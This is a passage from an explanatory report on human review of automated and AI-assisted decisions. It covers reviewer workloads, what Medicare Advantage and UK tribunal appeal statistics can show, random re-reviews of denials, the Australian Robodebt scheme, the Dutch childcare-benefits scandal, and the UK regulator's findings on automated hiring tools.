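Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, similarly argues that requiring human oversight can create a false sense of security and let public agencies and their suppliers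 avoid responsibility for a faulty algorithm.

A reviewer's managers may also question her when she overrides the software, as Polish counsellors feared, while the public will question her if she approves a decision that later becomes a scandal. Few decisions receive any public attention, so in most cases only the first risk is real and agreeing with the software is safer for her.

Elish's idea doesn't excuse everyone who signs. A doctor who rejects 50 claims in ten seconds knows she has not considered them, and she has professional duties that a call handler does not. It is fair to hold her responsible for how she used the time and information she had, and her managers for how much of each they gave her. An investigator can tell her responsibility from theirs only if the organisation keeps its quotas, scorecards and disciplinary records along with the case files.

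### Protecting the reviewer's judgement

The most direct remedy is to base staffing on the time a proper review takes. Suppose the benefits agency has 400 cases a day. At nine minutes each, it needs ten reviewers. At 30 minutes each, it needs 34, which it may be unable to afford. But if 300 of the cases are simple enough for five minutes and only 100 need half an hour, 13 reviewers are enough. Choosing the 100 is difficult, because the claimant's case looks simple until someone asks about her brother. Anyone who says a fact in their case is wrong should therefore get the longer review.

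A legal minimum time for every case would be easier to enforce but less useful. Some cases need only a minute, and a reviewer can leave a file open while she does something else. Review times are more useful for spotting impossible workloads, such as 121,000 denials by one doctor in two months.

A reviewer should not be penalized for overriding a decision. If an override takes 20 minutes, it should count as 20 minutes of work towards her target, not as one case. Managers also need to protect her from retaliation. Colorado's August draft made this protection a condition of real authority. Managers can still check her work by having a colleague re-examine a random sample of the decisions she confirmed and the ones she changed. She should answer for errors in either group. A target for the number of overrides would be no better than a target for agreement, because it would push her to change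 correct decisions.

Pay should not depend on how many people a reviewer or contractor refuses. CMS could pay the WISeR companies a fixed fee for each review, whatever the result. CMS would then pay even if the reviews saved nothing, and it would still need audits because the companies would profit from working as fast as possible. If CMS keeps the savings share, it could charge a penalty for each wrong denial that an audit finds, so that even a company with a low score would have a reason to avoid further mistakes.

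Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* reports that a growing number of states also require health insurers to keep people in charge of medical decisions. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another qualified professional to make any denial on medical grounds, after considering the patient's own clinical history. The requirement to consider the patient's history is the more important one, because many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches. A former executive said that the company's lawyers had approved that system.

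State laws also have limited reach. They do not govern CMS's reviews in traditional Medicare, and federal law overrode several state claims against UnitedHealth over its private Medicare plans. The claims that survived rest on the company's statement that clinical staff and physicians would decide. Patients in such plans may therefore have more success enforcing the insurer's promises than state law.

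## Who appeals, and what appeal statistics can show

Medicare Advantage plans, which are private Medicare plans such as UnitedHealth's, usually require prior authorisation for expensive care, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. When patients or their doctors appeal against a refusal, insurers reverse it about four times in five. But only about one refusal in nine leads to an appeal, and the people who appeal are not a random selection, so the reversal rate doesn't establish that most refusals are wrong.

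### The latest figures

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, uses data that insurers must send to the federal government. KFF found that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or providers appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

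KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a newer overturn rate of 67% for the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers in 2025. This figure covers fewer insurers than the earlier 80.7%, leaves out urgent requests and gives more weight to insurers with more members, so the drop does not show that appeals became harder to win. Insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so 2024 is the latest year for which KFF gives both an appeal rate and an overturn rate.

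In Britain, *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) covers benefit appeals that reach the independent tribunal, which claimants can use only after mandatory reconsideration. From April to June 2026 the tribunal closed 31,000 cases, 20,000 of them at a hearing, and it changed the decision in the claimant's favour in 60% of those heard. The rate was 67% for the disability benefit PIP and 45% for Universal Credit. According to DWP, though, tribunal hearings have overturned about 3% of initial PIP decisions. The two PIP figures are compatible because most decisions never reach a hearing. Many claimants get what they asked for, some give up, and DWP changes other decisions earlier in the process.

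All these figures mix AI-assisted decisions with ordinary ones. KFF notes that some insurers use AI to review requests, but the federal data do not identify those requests, and DWP case managers decide PIP claims. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), comes closest to providing statistics on a particular tool. It covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, the company behind the nH Predict tool, handled half of these requests in June 2024. HHS OIG found that naviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves, and that insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed. But the reversal rate for all appealed skilled nursing refusals was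 95%, so other reviewers' refusals were overturned nearly as often, and the figures do not show when naviHealth's staff followed the tool.

### What the missing appeals could hide

At the 2024 rates, 11.5 of every 100 refusals lead to an appeal, and the other 88.5 get no such review. Insurers reverse about nine of the appealed refusals and uphold about two.

Suppose for now that every reversal corrects an error. If *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal and *e* is the error rate among the rest, the share of refusals that are wrong and stay uncorrected is (1 − *a*) × *e*. The statistics provide *a*, which is 0.115, but not *e*. The result depends almost entirely on what one assumes about it:

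| Assumed error rate among refusals that nobody appealed | Uncorrected errors per 100 refusals | Uncorrected errors in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as among appealed refusals (80.7%) | 71 | 2.9 million |
| Half as high (40.4%) | 36 | 1.5 million |
| A tenth as high (8.1%) | 7 | 0.3 million |

Combining the 2025 overturn rate of 67% with the 2024 appeal rate would lower the first two results to 59 and 30, but the two rates come from different groups of insurers. Either way, the uncertainty about people who did not appeal is far larger than the difference between the two years.

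The same data can therefore support opposite claims. An insurer that reversed nine refusals in 100 can say that 91% of its refusals stood, while a critic can say that four in five were wrong. The insurer is assuming that everyone who did not appeal was correctly refused, and the critic that they were wrongly refused as often as the people who did appeal.

### Why appeals succeed

An appeal can succeed even though the first decision was reasonable. The claimant with the joint account may win because of bank records that the first official did not have. The first decision was an error only if the official should have asked for them. KFF notes that insurers' high overturn rates may also reflect missing documents.

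However, new documents do not always explain a reversal that follows them. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes a cancer patient whose insurer refused a scan. Her doctor sent more information and appealed, and the insurer approved the scan five weeks after the original request. Doctors working for the inspector general found that the original request had already contained enough to justify the scan, even though the reversal appeared to rest on new evidence. In another case, an insurer refused a Botox treatment for lack of records that were already in its file.

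Selection also raises the overturn rate. A doctor with limited time will appeal the refusals she expects to win, and a patient with a weak case may decide not to bother. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The last column here multiplies the appeal rate by the overturn rate:

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversals per 100 refusals |
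|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13 |

Skilled nursing appeals succeeded more than twice as often as those for the other two types of care, but because fewer people appealed, the number of reversals per 100 refusals was only about 30% higher. Selection would produce this pattern, with weaker cases coming in as more people appeal, but the pattern doesn't prove selection, since these types of care also differ in price, patients and how often insurers refuse them.

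The selection of stronger cases for appeal cannot fully explain overturn rates. Patients and providers appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's refusals in 2024. If these had been only the strongest cases, Kaiser should have reversed a very high share of them, but it reversed 51%, the lowest rate among the large insurers. Centene reversed 95.5%. The American Hospital Association, which represents hospitals, reports that overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%. Differences this large probably come partly from how insurers handle appeals, not just from the patients' evidence.

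Insurers may also reverse a refusal to avoid outside scrutiny. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF points out that losing that review would harm the plan's star rating, the public measure of its quality, so an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse the refusal. Medicaid managed care plans and the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces have no automatic outside medical review, and their overturn rates in 2025 were 47% and 43%. The inspector general has suggested that the automatic review makes Medicare Advantage insurers check appeals more carefully, in which case a high overturn rate is partly a sign that the appeal process works.

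A low overturn rate is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the first decisions were good, or that the person hearing the appeal had to apply the same formula, as in Arkansas. Settlements can also lower the rate. The tribunal's 67%, for example, leaves out the PIP appeals that DWP conceded before the hearing.

### Checking refusals that nobody appealed

Re-reviewing a random sample of unappealed refusals would provide the missing error rate. An agency or an outside body would select the cases, have competent people decide them again, and count how many decisions change. The inspector general did something close to this for Medicare Advantage in a 2022 report.

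The sample was 250 refusals of prior authorisation, drawn at random from those that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Ineligible cases were excluded, and coding experts compared each remaining file with Medicare's coverage rules. If a case depended on medical need, a doctor read the records, and a panel of three doctors had to agree before the refused treatment counted as necessary.

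An estimated 13% of the refusals were mistaken, because the requests met the coverage rules. Within three months, insurers had reversed about a quarter of these mistaken refusals (3% of all refusals), mostly after appeals. About three-quarters (10% of all refusals) remained uncorrected. In the sample, insurers reversed every mistaken refusal that someone had appealed.

Across Medicare Advantage, people appealed 7.5% of refusals that year. If people appealed these insurers' refusals at the same rate, the 10 uncorrected errors came from about 92 unappealed refusals, an error rate of 11%. The same error rate in 2024 would mean about 10 uncorrected errors per 100 refusals, or roughly 400,000 in total. This is far below the 71 or 36 per 100 in the first two scenarios, but still slightly more than the number of refusals that insurers reversed on appeal.

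The 11% is a rough estimate, partly because the sample was small. Some of the 13% may also have been lawful, since insurers had applied their own clinical criteria and the government's guidance did not make clear which criteria they could add. But the reviewers worked from the insurers' files. If a doctor had forgotten to send a scan that proved the patient's need, the reviewers would have counted the refusal as correct. On appeal, the doctor could have sent the scan and won. Reviewers using the same method would have approved DWP's decision on the joint account, because the file contained only the balance. Re-reviewing files therefore finds cases where the decision-maker misread the evidence or the rules, but misses many where nobody asked for the right evidence.

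US unemployment insurance has a better way to measure wrongful denials. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains that every state must investigate random samples of its denials each year: 150 for insufficient earnings, 150 based on why the job ended, and 150 based on other conditions, such as looking for work. Investigators review the file and seek facts from the worker, the employer and others. The results measure how often denials were wrong rather than how often workers appealed. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a National Employment Law Project guide to the data, reports that between 9% and 19% of denials over the past ten years were improper, meaning that the worker was entitled to benefits.

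In 2023, 11% of denials for insufficient earnings were improper nationally, compared with 26% in California and 35% in Georgia. In Georgia, wrong wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in these denials. A worker who does not know that her employer underreported her pay has no obvious reason to appeal, so appeals alone would be a poor way to find this problem.

A re-review must define an error carefully. California's investigators, for example, found something wrong with 97% of the denials for insufficient earnings. In most of these cases, the agency had not properly checked whether more recent wages would qualify the worker. Those errors are worth fixing, but the workers would not have been paid anyway, because their more recent wages did not qualify them either.

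The Department of Labor also publishes an adjusted rate, which leaves out improper denials that the agency or an appeal had already corrected before the investigation ended. This rate approximates how often denials are wrong and remain uncorrected, which appeal statistics cannot show. The difference between the adjusted and unadjusted rates shows how much the normal process had fixed by then. But the investigations may miss some errors too, because they often lack the worker's side. In the 2024 samples, investigators had no contact with the worker in 56% of the cases about earnings and 50% of those about why the job ended.

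Michigan's review of its unappealed fraud penalties showed that unappealed decisions can be far worse than either set of results suggests. Before that review, an official could have cited the small number of appeals as evidence that the system was accurate.

An agency running an AI-assisted programme could wait until the appeal deadline has passed and then draw 400 unappealed refusals at random. A reviewer with decision authority would contact each person, tell them which fact decided the case and ask whether it is correct. If 40 of the 400 refusals were wrong, the error rate among all unappealed refusals would probably be between 7% and 13%. The agency should also record what the software contributed to each case. To compare AI-assisted refusals with those made without AI, it would need a sample of each. With 400 in each group, a gap of two or three percentage points could easily be due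 to chance, and even a larger gap might exist because the software handles different kinds of cases.

### Why people do not appeal

Some people do not appeal because they accept the decision or no longer need the treatment. Over a quarter of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024 were partial. An insurer might approve ten of 14 therapy sessions, for instance, and the patient may be content with that. Others may want to appeal but never manage to. Appeal statistics do not separate these groups, so the evidence on people's reasons comes mostly from interviews and individual cases.

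Before appealing a decision, a person has to know about it and understand it. Notices can go astray, as Michelle Davison's did in Michigan. Those that arrive may be unclear. KFF's earlier research found that a quarter of insured adults had difficulty understanding particular terms their insurer used.

Appealing also takes effort, at a time when the person may be least able to make it. Exhaustion and the expectation of losing kept several of the PIP claimants DWP interviewed from appealing. The wait for the tribunal is also discouraging. The cases it closed between April and June 2026 were 37 weeks old on average, and about 129,000 were still open. O'Rourke makes a similar point about unemployed workers, who have to look for a job and find money for rent while they appeal.

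For hospital patients, the problem is too little time. Refusals of post-hospital care delayed it by five to six days on average, and KFF notes that many patients pay a daily charge while they wait. Patients can appeal, pay for the care themselves or go without. A family that cannot pay may accept cheaper care at home because it is available immediately, and the refusal will then appear in the insurer's figures as one that nobody appealed.

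Some people fear losing what they already have if they challenge a decision. A PIP claimant with a lower award than she expected can ask for a reconsideration, but the official looks at the whole award again and may reduce it. Someone who depends on the money may reasonably choose to keep a payment that is too low. So low awards may go unchallenged more often than complete refusals, even if they are wrong just as often.

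Help with appealing probably matters a great deal. A doctor's office can appeal for a Medicare patient, and its staff may have done so many times. Someone claiming unemployment benefit or Universal Credit often has to find an adviser or manage alone. Provider involvement may also help explain differences within traditional Medicare, the government-run programme. In 2022, people appealed 19.6% of refusals for repeated ambulance trips but only 1.5% of those for medical equipment such as wheelchairs. An ambulance company with regular passengers has a good reason to appeal, while a supplier may not think one piece of equipment is worth the work. The few equipment appeals succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 26% for the ambulance trips, so the low appeal rate for equipment did not mean the cases were hopeless.

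The people least likely to appeal are probably those who are very ill or exhausted, have moved, have nobody to help them, or stand to gain little. The Medicare Advantage data cannot confirm this because insurers report totals for each contract, not the characteristics of the people who appealed. Insurers refused 40% of nursing home residents' requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% of everyone else's, and many residents may rely on relatives or staff to object for them.

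Low appeal rates also weaken rules that rely on appeals to hold reviewers accountable. In the WISeR pilot, contractors earn nothing from a denial that is overturned on appeal, but people appealed only 6.4% of prior authorisation denials in traditional Medicare in 2022.

### Raising the appeal rate

The surest way to get more cases reviewed is to make review automatic. Medicare Advantage does this at the second stage, where every refusal that the insurer upholds goes to the independent reviewer. A British claimant who loses her mandatory reconsideration has to start a separate appeal. DWP could instead send her case to the tribunal automatically unless she objected. But the tribunal already has more cases than it can clear, and some claimants would not want to risk their existing award.

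Agencies can also make the first appeal easier. Along with a clear decision letter, they could send a form that the claimant only has to tick and sign. A phone call would reach some people who do not open letters. An agency could test these measures by giving them to a random half of the people it refuses and comparing how many in each half appeal and win.

A rise in appeals does not by itself show that access has improved. Benefit appeals to the British tribunal were 55% higher in April to June 2026 than a year earlier. This may be partly because DWP is reconsidering decisions faster, so more people reach the point where they can appeal. It could also reflect more decisions, worse decisions or better advice.

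An agency that makes appealing easier should expect its overturn rate to fall. Suppose 12 of every 100 people it refuses now appeal and ten win, an overturn rate of 83%. After it improves its letters, 30 appeal and 18 win, or 60%. Eight more people in every 100 refused have had a wrong decision corrected, though the agency's first decisions are no better than before. A manager who watched only the overturn rate might wrongly conclude that first decisions had improved or that the new appeals were a waste of time.

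## What happens after a successful appeal

A successful appeal appears in the statistics as one more corrected decision, but the correction can take several forms. The agency may have to stop the harm while the appeal is pending, restore what the person lost, correct its data about them, or correct the rule or model that produced the decision.

### From one case to the whole system

Suppose the claimant with the joint account wins at the tribunal. Universal Credit falls by £4.35 a month for every £250, or part of that, of savings above £6,000. Her share of the account is £8,500, so she should have lost only £43.50 a month.

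A stay would have continued her payments while she waited, much as *Goldberg* requires for US welfare recipients. She had no stay, so DWP now owes her the missing payments. Back pay covers the benefit but not the late fees on her rent or the interest on a loan she took out to buy food, and it won't return her home if she lost it.

DWP also has to record that half the money belongs to her brother. Otherwise her bank may report the same £17,000 next year, and DWP may end her claim again. Finally, someone has to find out why DWP counted the whole balance as hers. Correcting her case is enough if one official forgot to ask, but if the guidance or the software treats every joint account this way, other people are losing their payments too.

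A reviewer can have full power to decide a claim without being able to change the system used in the original decision. The tribunal's ruling on one claim does not bind the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in other cases, and the tribunal cannot order the department to retrain a model.

A learned model is also harder to correct than a written rule. If developers correct one wrong outcome among 500,000 training cases, the model will behave almost exactly as before. They may need to add the number of account holders as an input, retrain the model, and test the new version on old cases to check that it does not create errors for other people. Until then, the agency can send every case involving a joint account to a caseworker.

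### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to November 2019. Before that, the welfare department also compared benefit records with tax data, but a compliance officer examined the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the person and the employer for more information. Robodebt removed this step, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who then headed the country's main appeals tribunal. Most cases ran online without any human involvement.

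Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. If her employer gave the tax office only a yearly total of $13,000, the software spread it over 26 fortnights at $500 each. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150 a fortnight, she would appear to have been overpaid $175 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or $2,275 in all, even though she owed nothing. The department assumed such overpayments were the recipient's fault and added a 10% "recovery fee".

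She then had to disprove the debt. If she did not reply, or the department rejected her explanation, it treated the calculation as correct. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, the scheme covered years as far back as 2010-11, so she might have needed payslips from a job she had left years earlier. The department had the power to demand them from the employer but stopped using it under Robodebt. It collected the money by reducing current benefits, seizing tax refunds and hiring debt collectors.

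The commission found that government lawyers had warned in December 2014 that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. It also found that the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), which recounts these findings, the government unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

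### 431 rulings that changed nothing else

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, its first tier questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions, about one for every 1,000 people who received a demand. Some of these decisions held that the debts were unlawful.

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of these decisions in March 2017. He sent the department legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written answer did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney set the debt aside because averaged tax data could not prove it existed. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge the decision, but the department kept averaging other people's income and did not mention his ruling to the tribunal in later cases.

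Carney could decide the debt in front of him but had no power over the scheme. The department also had an excuse for disagreeing with him, since around 114 decisions in the same period had accepted averaging. It could have resolved the conflict by appealing to the tribunal's second tier, but that tier usually published its decisions, while first-tier rulings stayed private. A May 2018 recommendation against one appeal included a warning that the appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

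As a result, other claimants could not look up the rulings that would have helped them, and the head of the department did not hear about those rulings either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Learning from merits review* (2024), quotes the commission's finding that the two departments involved had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or raising important ones with senior officials.

### Refunds and settlements

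The scheme ended only after court cases. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department reduced it to zero before a judge could rule on averaging. In a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in November 2019 that it had no lawful basis for the debt. The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone and later agreed to refund the money.

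A refund does not compensate someone for years without the money. A class action first settled in 2021 for $112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest and legal costs. Divided equally among the 381,000 people who had paid, it would have been less than $300 each.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These documents supported the much more serious claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to a new settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million for compensation, and Justice Beach approved it in June 2026.

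Under Australia's new robodebt settlement, most people who repaid a debt calculated by averaging their income can take $1,750 without proving any loss. Those who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get $1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives dates of October 2026 to March 2027 for the fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individual ones, so someone who received a demand in 2016 may wait 12 years for full compensation.

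People also had to register. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 claimants registered, fewer than a third of those who received unlawful demands. One objector to the settlement pointed out that the 2021 payments had not required registration, and that many of those affected were unlikely to realise they now had to register. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

### What Australia changed

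The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency not start or continue recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows this. It also recommended that the government let independent experts examine its business rules and algorithms. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle.

In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal. It must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law, and it can compel a department to attend a hearing. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems and can send an important case to a senior panel. Most other members must consider the panel's decisions in similar cases. Kyrou believes that a tribunal with these powers would have acted on averaging by March 2017, but he acknowledges that a department could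 still avoid the panel by settling with the claimant.

The effect of these powers also depends on what agencies do with a ruling. The ombudsman examined four agencies that accounted for about 96% of the old tribunal's new cases. Most had no agency-wide method for improving decisions after tribunal cases, and they made particularly little use of settled cases. The ombudsman recommended quarterly reports to senior executives on trends, overturn rates and settlements.

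A related problem with "income apportionment" soon tested the new arrangements. From at least 2003 to 2020, officials had used this method to spread wages across two or more benefit periods, even if the person had not earned them in all of those periods. It affected around 5.5 million debts, according to the Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025). In August 2024 a tribunal decision cast doubt on the department's method for recalculating these debts, and the department announced that it would keep to its own interpretation.

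This looked like Robodebt, except that the disagreement was public and a court could settle it. Matthew Chaplin, whose debt was at issue, took the case to the Federal Court and then the High Court. Both courts accepted the department's interpretation, and the High Court's decision, in June 2026, was unanimous. Tribunals can be wrong, so an agency needs to be able to contest a ruling. But it should have to do so openly and within a fixed time, or else apply the ruling to similar cases.

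The dispute also led to a very large pause in debt recovery, which the department began in October 2023 for potentially affected debts and extended to more debts in April 2024. While the Federal Court considered the case, the department stopped raising new debts of this kind and paused internal reviews, except for people with compelling personal reasons (Department of Social Services, 2025). Pausing recovery protects people who are disputing a debt, but they wait longer for an answer if their reviews are paused too.

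Victoria Legal Aid reports that Parliament retrospectively validated the apportioned debts with a 2025 law, so the government could keep the money it had collected and continue to recover the rest. People can apply for up to $600 for each affected debt, according to the Department of Social Services (2026).

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, which the country's data protection authority later found discriminatory. Amnesty International reported that the officials did not know why an application had scored highly. Other parents came under suspicion without the model, because the tax office was investigating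 their childminding agency.

The worst financial damage came from the rule for recovering benefits. Suppose childcare cost €10,000 a year and the benefit covered €9,000. If the parents could prove only €900 of the €1,000 they had to pay themselves, the tax office reclaimed the entire €9,000. An official could therefore check a flagged file carefully, find a real €100 gap, and still ruin the family by applying the rule.

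Appealing did little to help more than 200 families whose childcare benefit payments the Dutch tax office stopped in 2014. The families had all used the same childminding agency. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the tax office had treated them unfairly and taken far too long to decide their objections. The ombudsman recommended compensation, but the tax office did not pay it at the time.

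Parents who went to court faced the same rule, because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, interpreted the law as requiring full recovery. Some district judges ruled for parents, but the Council of State overturned their rulings, and other judges followed its interpretation. In October 2019 it changed its interpretation and held that the benefit should be in proportion to the costs parents could prove, and that the tax office could recover less if full recovery would be disproportionate. The parents in the example would then owe about €90. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed the tax office, the government, parliament and the courts, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

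Australian tribunal members corrected individual debts, but their reasoning did not affect other cases. Publishing their rulings would have helped claimants. In the Netherlands, the court's reasoning applied to every case, but it was wrong for years, and publishing the rulings helped to spread a harsh rule. That reach also meant the 2019 decision could change the rule for everyone, although families who had already lost their money still needed a separate remedy.

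### Compensation in the Netherlands

About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government recognised more than 43,000 as victims, who each receive at least €30,000. Eerste Kamer (2026), a set of government answers to the Dutch senate, reports an average of about €40,400 and a total of over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. By February 2026 nearly every applicant had received an assessment, but about 7,400 had objections pending, according to the Dutch government's website (Rijksoverheid, *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen*, 2026).

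Compensation for larger losses, such as a home or a job, takes much longer. By March around 19,000 parents had claimed for additional damage and 3,300 had received compensation. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that 9,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to help them all. The government asked them to choose between two faster routes that pay standard amounts. But on one of these, parents were waiting 180 days for work on their claim to start, according to Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The government still aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027. In October it sent parliament a bill that sets clearer steps and deadlines for the support that municipalities give parents, according to Enneking's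 *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026).

Money cannot undo all the harm to affected families, some of whom also had children taken into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the authorities will not re-examine all the files on those placements for now, despite an earlier promise to do so.

Compensation has probably also gone to people who were not victims. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* describes a family that received more than €690,000 because the government assumed the tax office had stopped their benefit without warning. A court found that the tax office had repeatedly written to ask for evidence. The newspaper NRC reported that thousands of others may have received compensation on the same assumption. The family's lawyer disputes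 the court's reasoning and expects to appeal.

### Making one appeal correct other decisions

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that follow. Anyone could then see when an agency had lost repeatedly on one point and changed nothing. A register would have exposed Robodebt's 431 rulings if it had also included cases the department settled.

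A duty to search for similar cases would help people who never appealed. After the claimant won, DWP could list every claim it had ended because of a joint account. Suppose there are 3,000, and an official checks 100 at random. Two errors would suggest that caseworkers usually ask the right question. If she finds 40, about 1,200 people have probably lost money wrongly, and DWP should contact all 3,000. It should then pay those it owes without making them apply, because many people who did not appeal would not apply either. Michigan did a similar search when it reviewed old fraud findings, but only because of a lawsuit.

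An agency can also decide in advance how many errors will lead it to suspend a tool. The overturn rate is a poor trigger because it depends on who appeals. Suppose instead that an agency tolerates 5% of refusals being wrong, re-examines 200 random refusals a month, and suspends the tool if it finds 20 or more errors. At a true error rate of 5%, it would expect about ten errors, and the chance of a false alarm in any given month is well below 1%. If the rate has risen to 15%, the agency has about a 98% chance of detecting the problem in the first month. But a fault that affects only joint accounts could add too few errors to reach the threshold, so several reversals for the same reason should trigger a separate check.

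An agency that suspends a tool needs a plan for staff to take over its work. It also has to suspend whatever caused the wrong decision, which may not be the tool. The Dutch tax office, for example, could have turned off its risk model and still demanded €9,000 over a missing €100.

Ombudsmen can investigate a pattern without waiting for a suitable appeal, but they usually cannot order an agency to change, and they depend on the information the agency gives them. The Royal Commission found that an ombudsman's report on Robodebt resulted from deception by officials, and it recommended a legal duty to assist investigations. Group claims can produce a binding result for hundreds of thousands of people, but they are slow, and, as the 2021 settlement shows, the result depends heavily on the documents that lawyers obtain.

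### The cost of looking beyond the case

Agencies object that they cannot study every appeal or reopen every similar case. The manager of the Australian department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that its 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made a year, according to The New Daily (2023). At 20 minutes each, reading them would take about 4,300 hours, roughly the work of three full-time employees. Those employees could pass the important rulings to senior officials.

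Reopening cases takes much more work. If the benefits agency needs half an hour to re-examine each of the 3,000 joint accounts, the search will take 1,500 hours and may delay other people's claims, so it makes sense to check a sample first. For small sums, it can be cheaper to give up the money. Australia decided to waive accidental debts of up to $250. Austaxpolicy expected this to cancel or prevent about 1.2 million debts in 2025-26.

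Delay can cost far more than checking. The Dutch government has set aside €11.7 billion for its recovery operation after the benefits scandal, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld*. That is about €270,000 per recognised victim, though the operation also covers debts, legal aid and other support.

The New Daily puts the cost of Robodebt at more than $2.4 billion. That figure appears to include the $1.763 billion in unlawful debts, which the government was never owed. The two settlements come to about $660 million, on top of the refunds. If the department had stopped averaging incomes after Carney's ruling in March 2017, it would still have owed some compensation, but the amount would not have kept growing for another two and a half years.

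## Appeals in hiring, where the job may already be filled

An employer that wrongly rejects an applicant may be unable to offer her the job after an appeal, because someone else may have accepted it before anyone reviews the rejection. A benefits agency that wrongly stops someone's payments can restart them and pay what it owes.

The rejected applicant also had no entitlement to the job. The claimant with the joint account should receive Universal Credit if she meets the conditions, no matter how many other people do. A job applicant can meet every requirement and still lose fairly to someone better, so a reviewer who finds a mistake in her score must still compare her with the other applicants to know whether the employer should have hired her, and one vacancy can produce hundreds of rejections on the same day. The software also usually comes from a vendor, so the recruiter who receives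 her complaint may be unable to explain the score. The vendor may be able to explain it but doesn't decide who gets the job.

### What the UK regulator found

*Recruitment rewired* (2026), a report by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, examines how much employers leave to these tools. According to its introduction, the ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025 that seemed likely to use them. It found these employers through web searches and vendors' published case studies, checked their privacy notices and careers pages, and chose them to cover a range of sectors, vendors and recruitment stages. It held video meetings with 16 and corresponded with the other 21. Some demonstrated their software, and the ICO also received privacy notices and risk assessments.

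The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 employers were probably making solely automated decisions. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who went through to the next stage.

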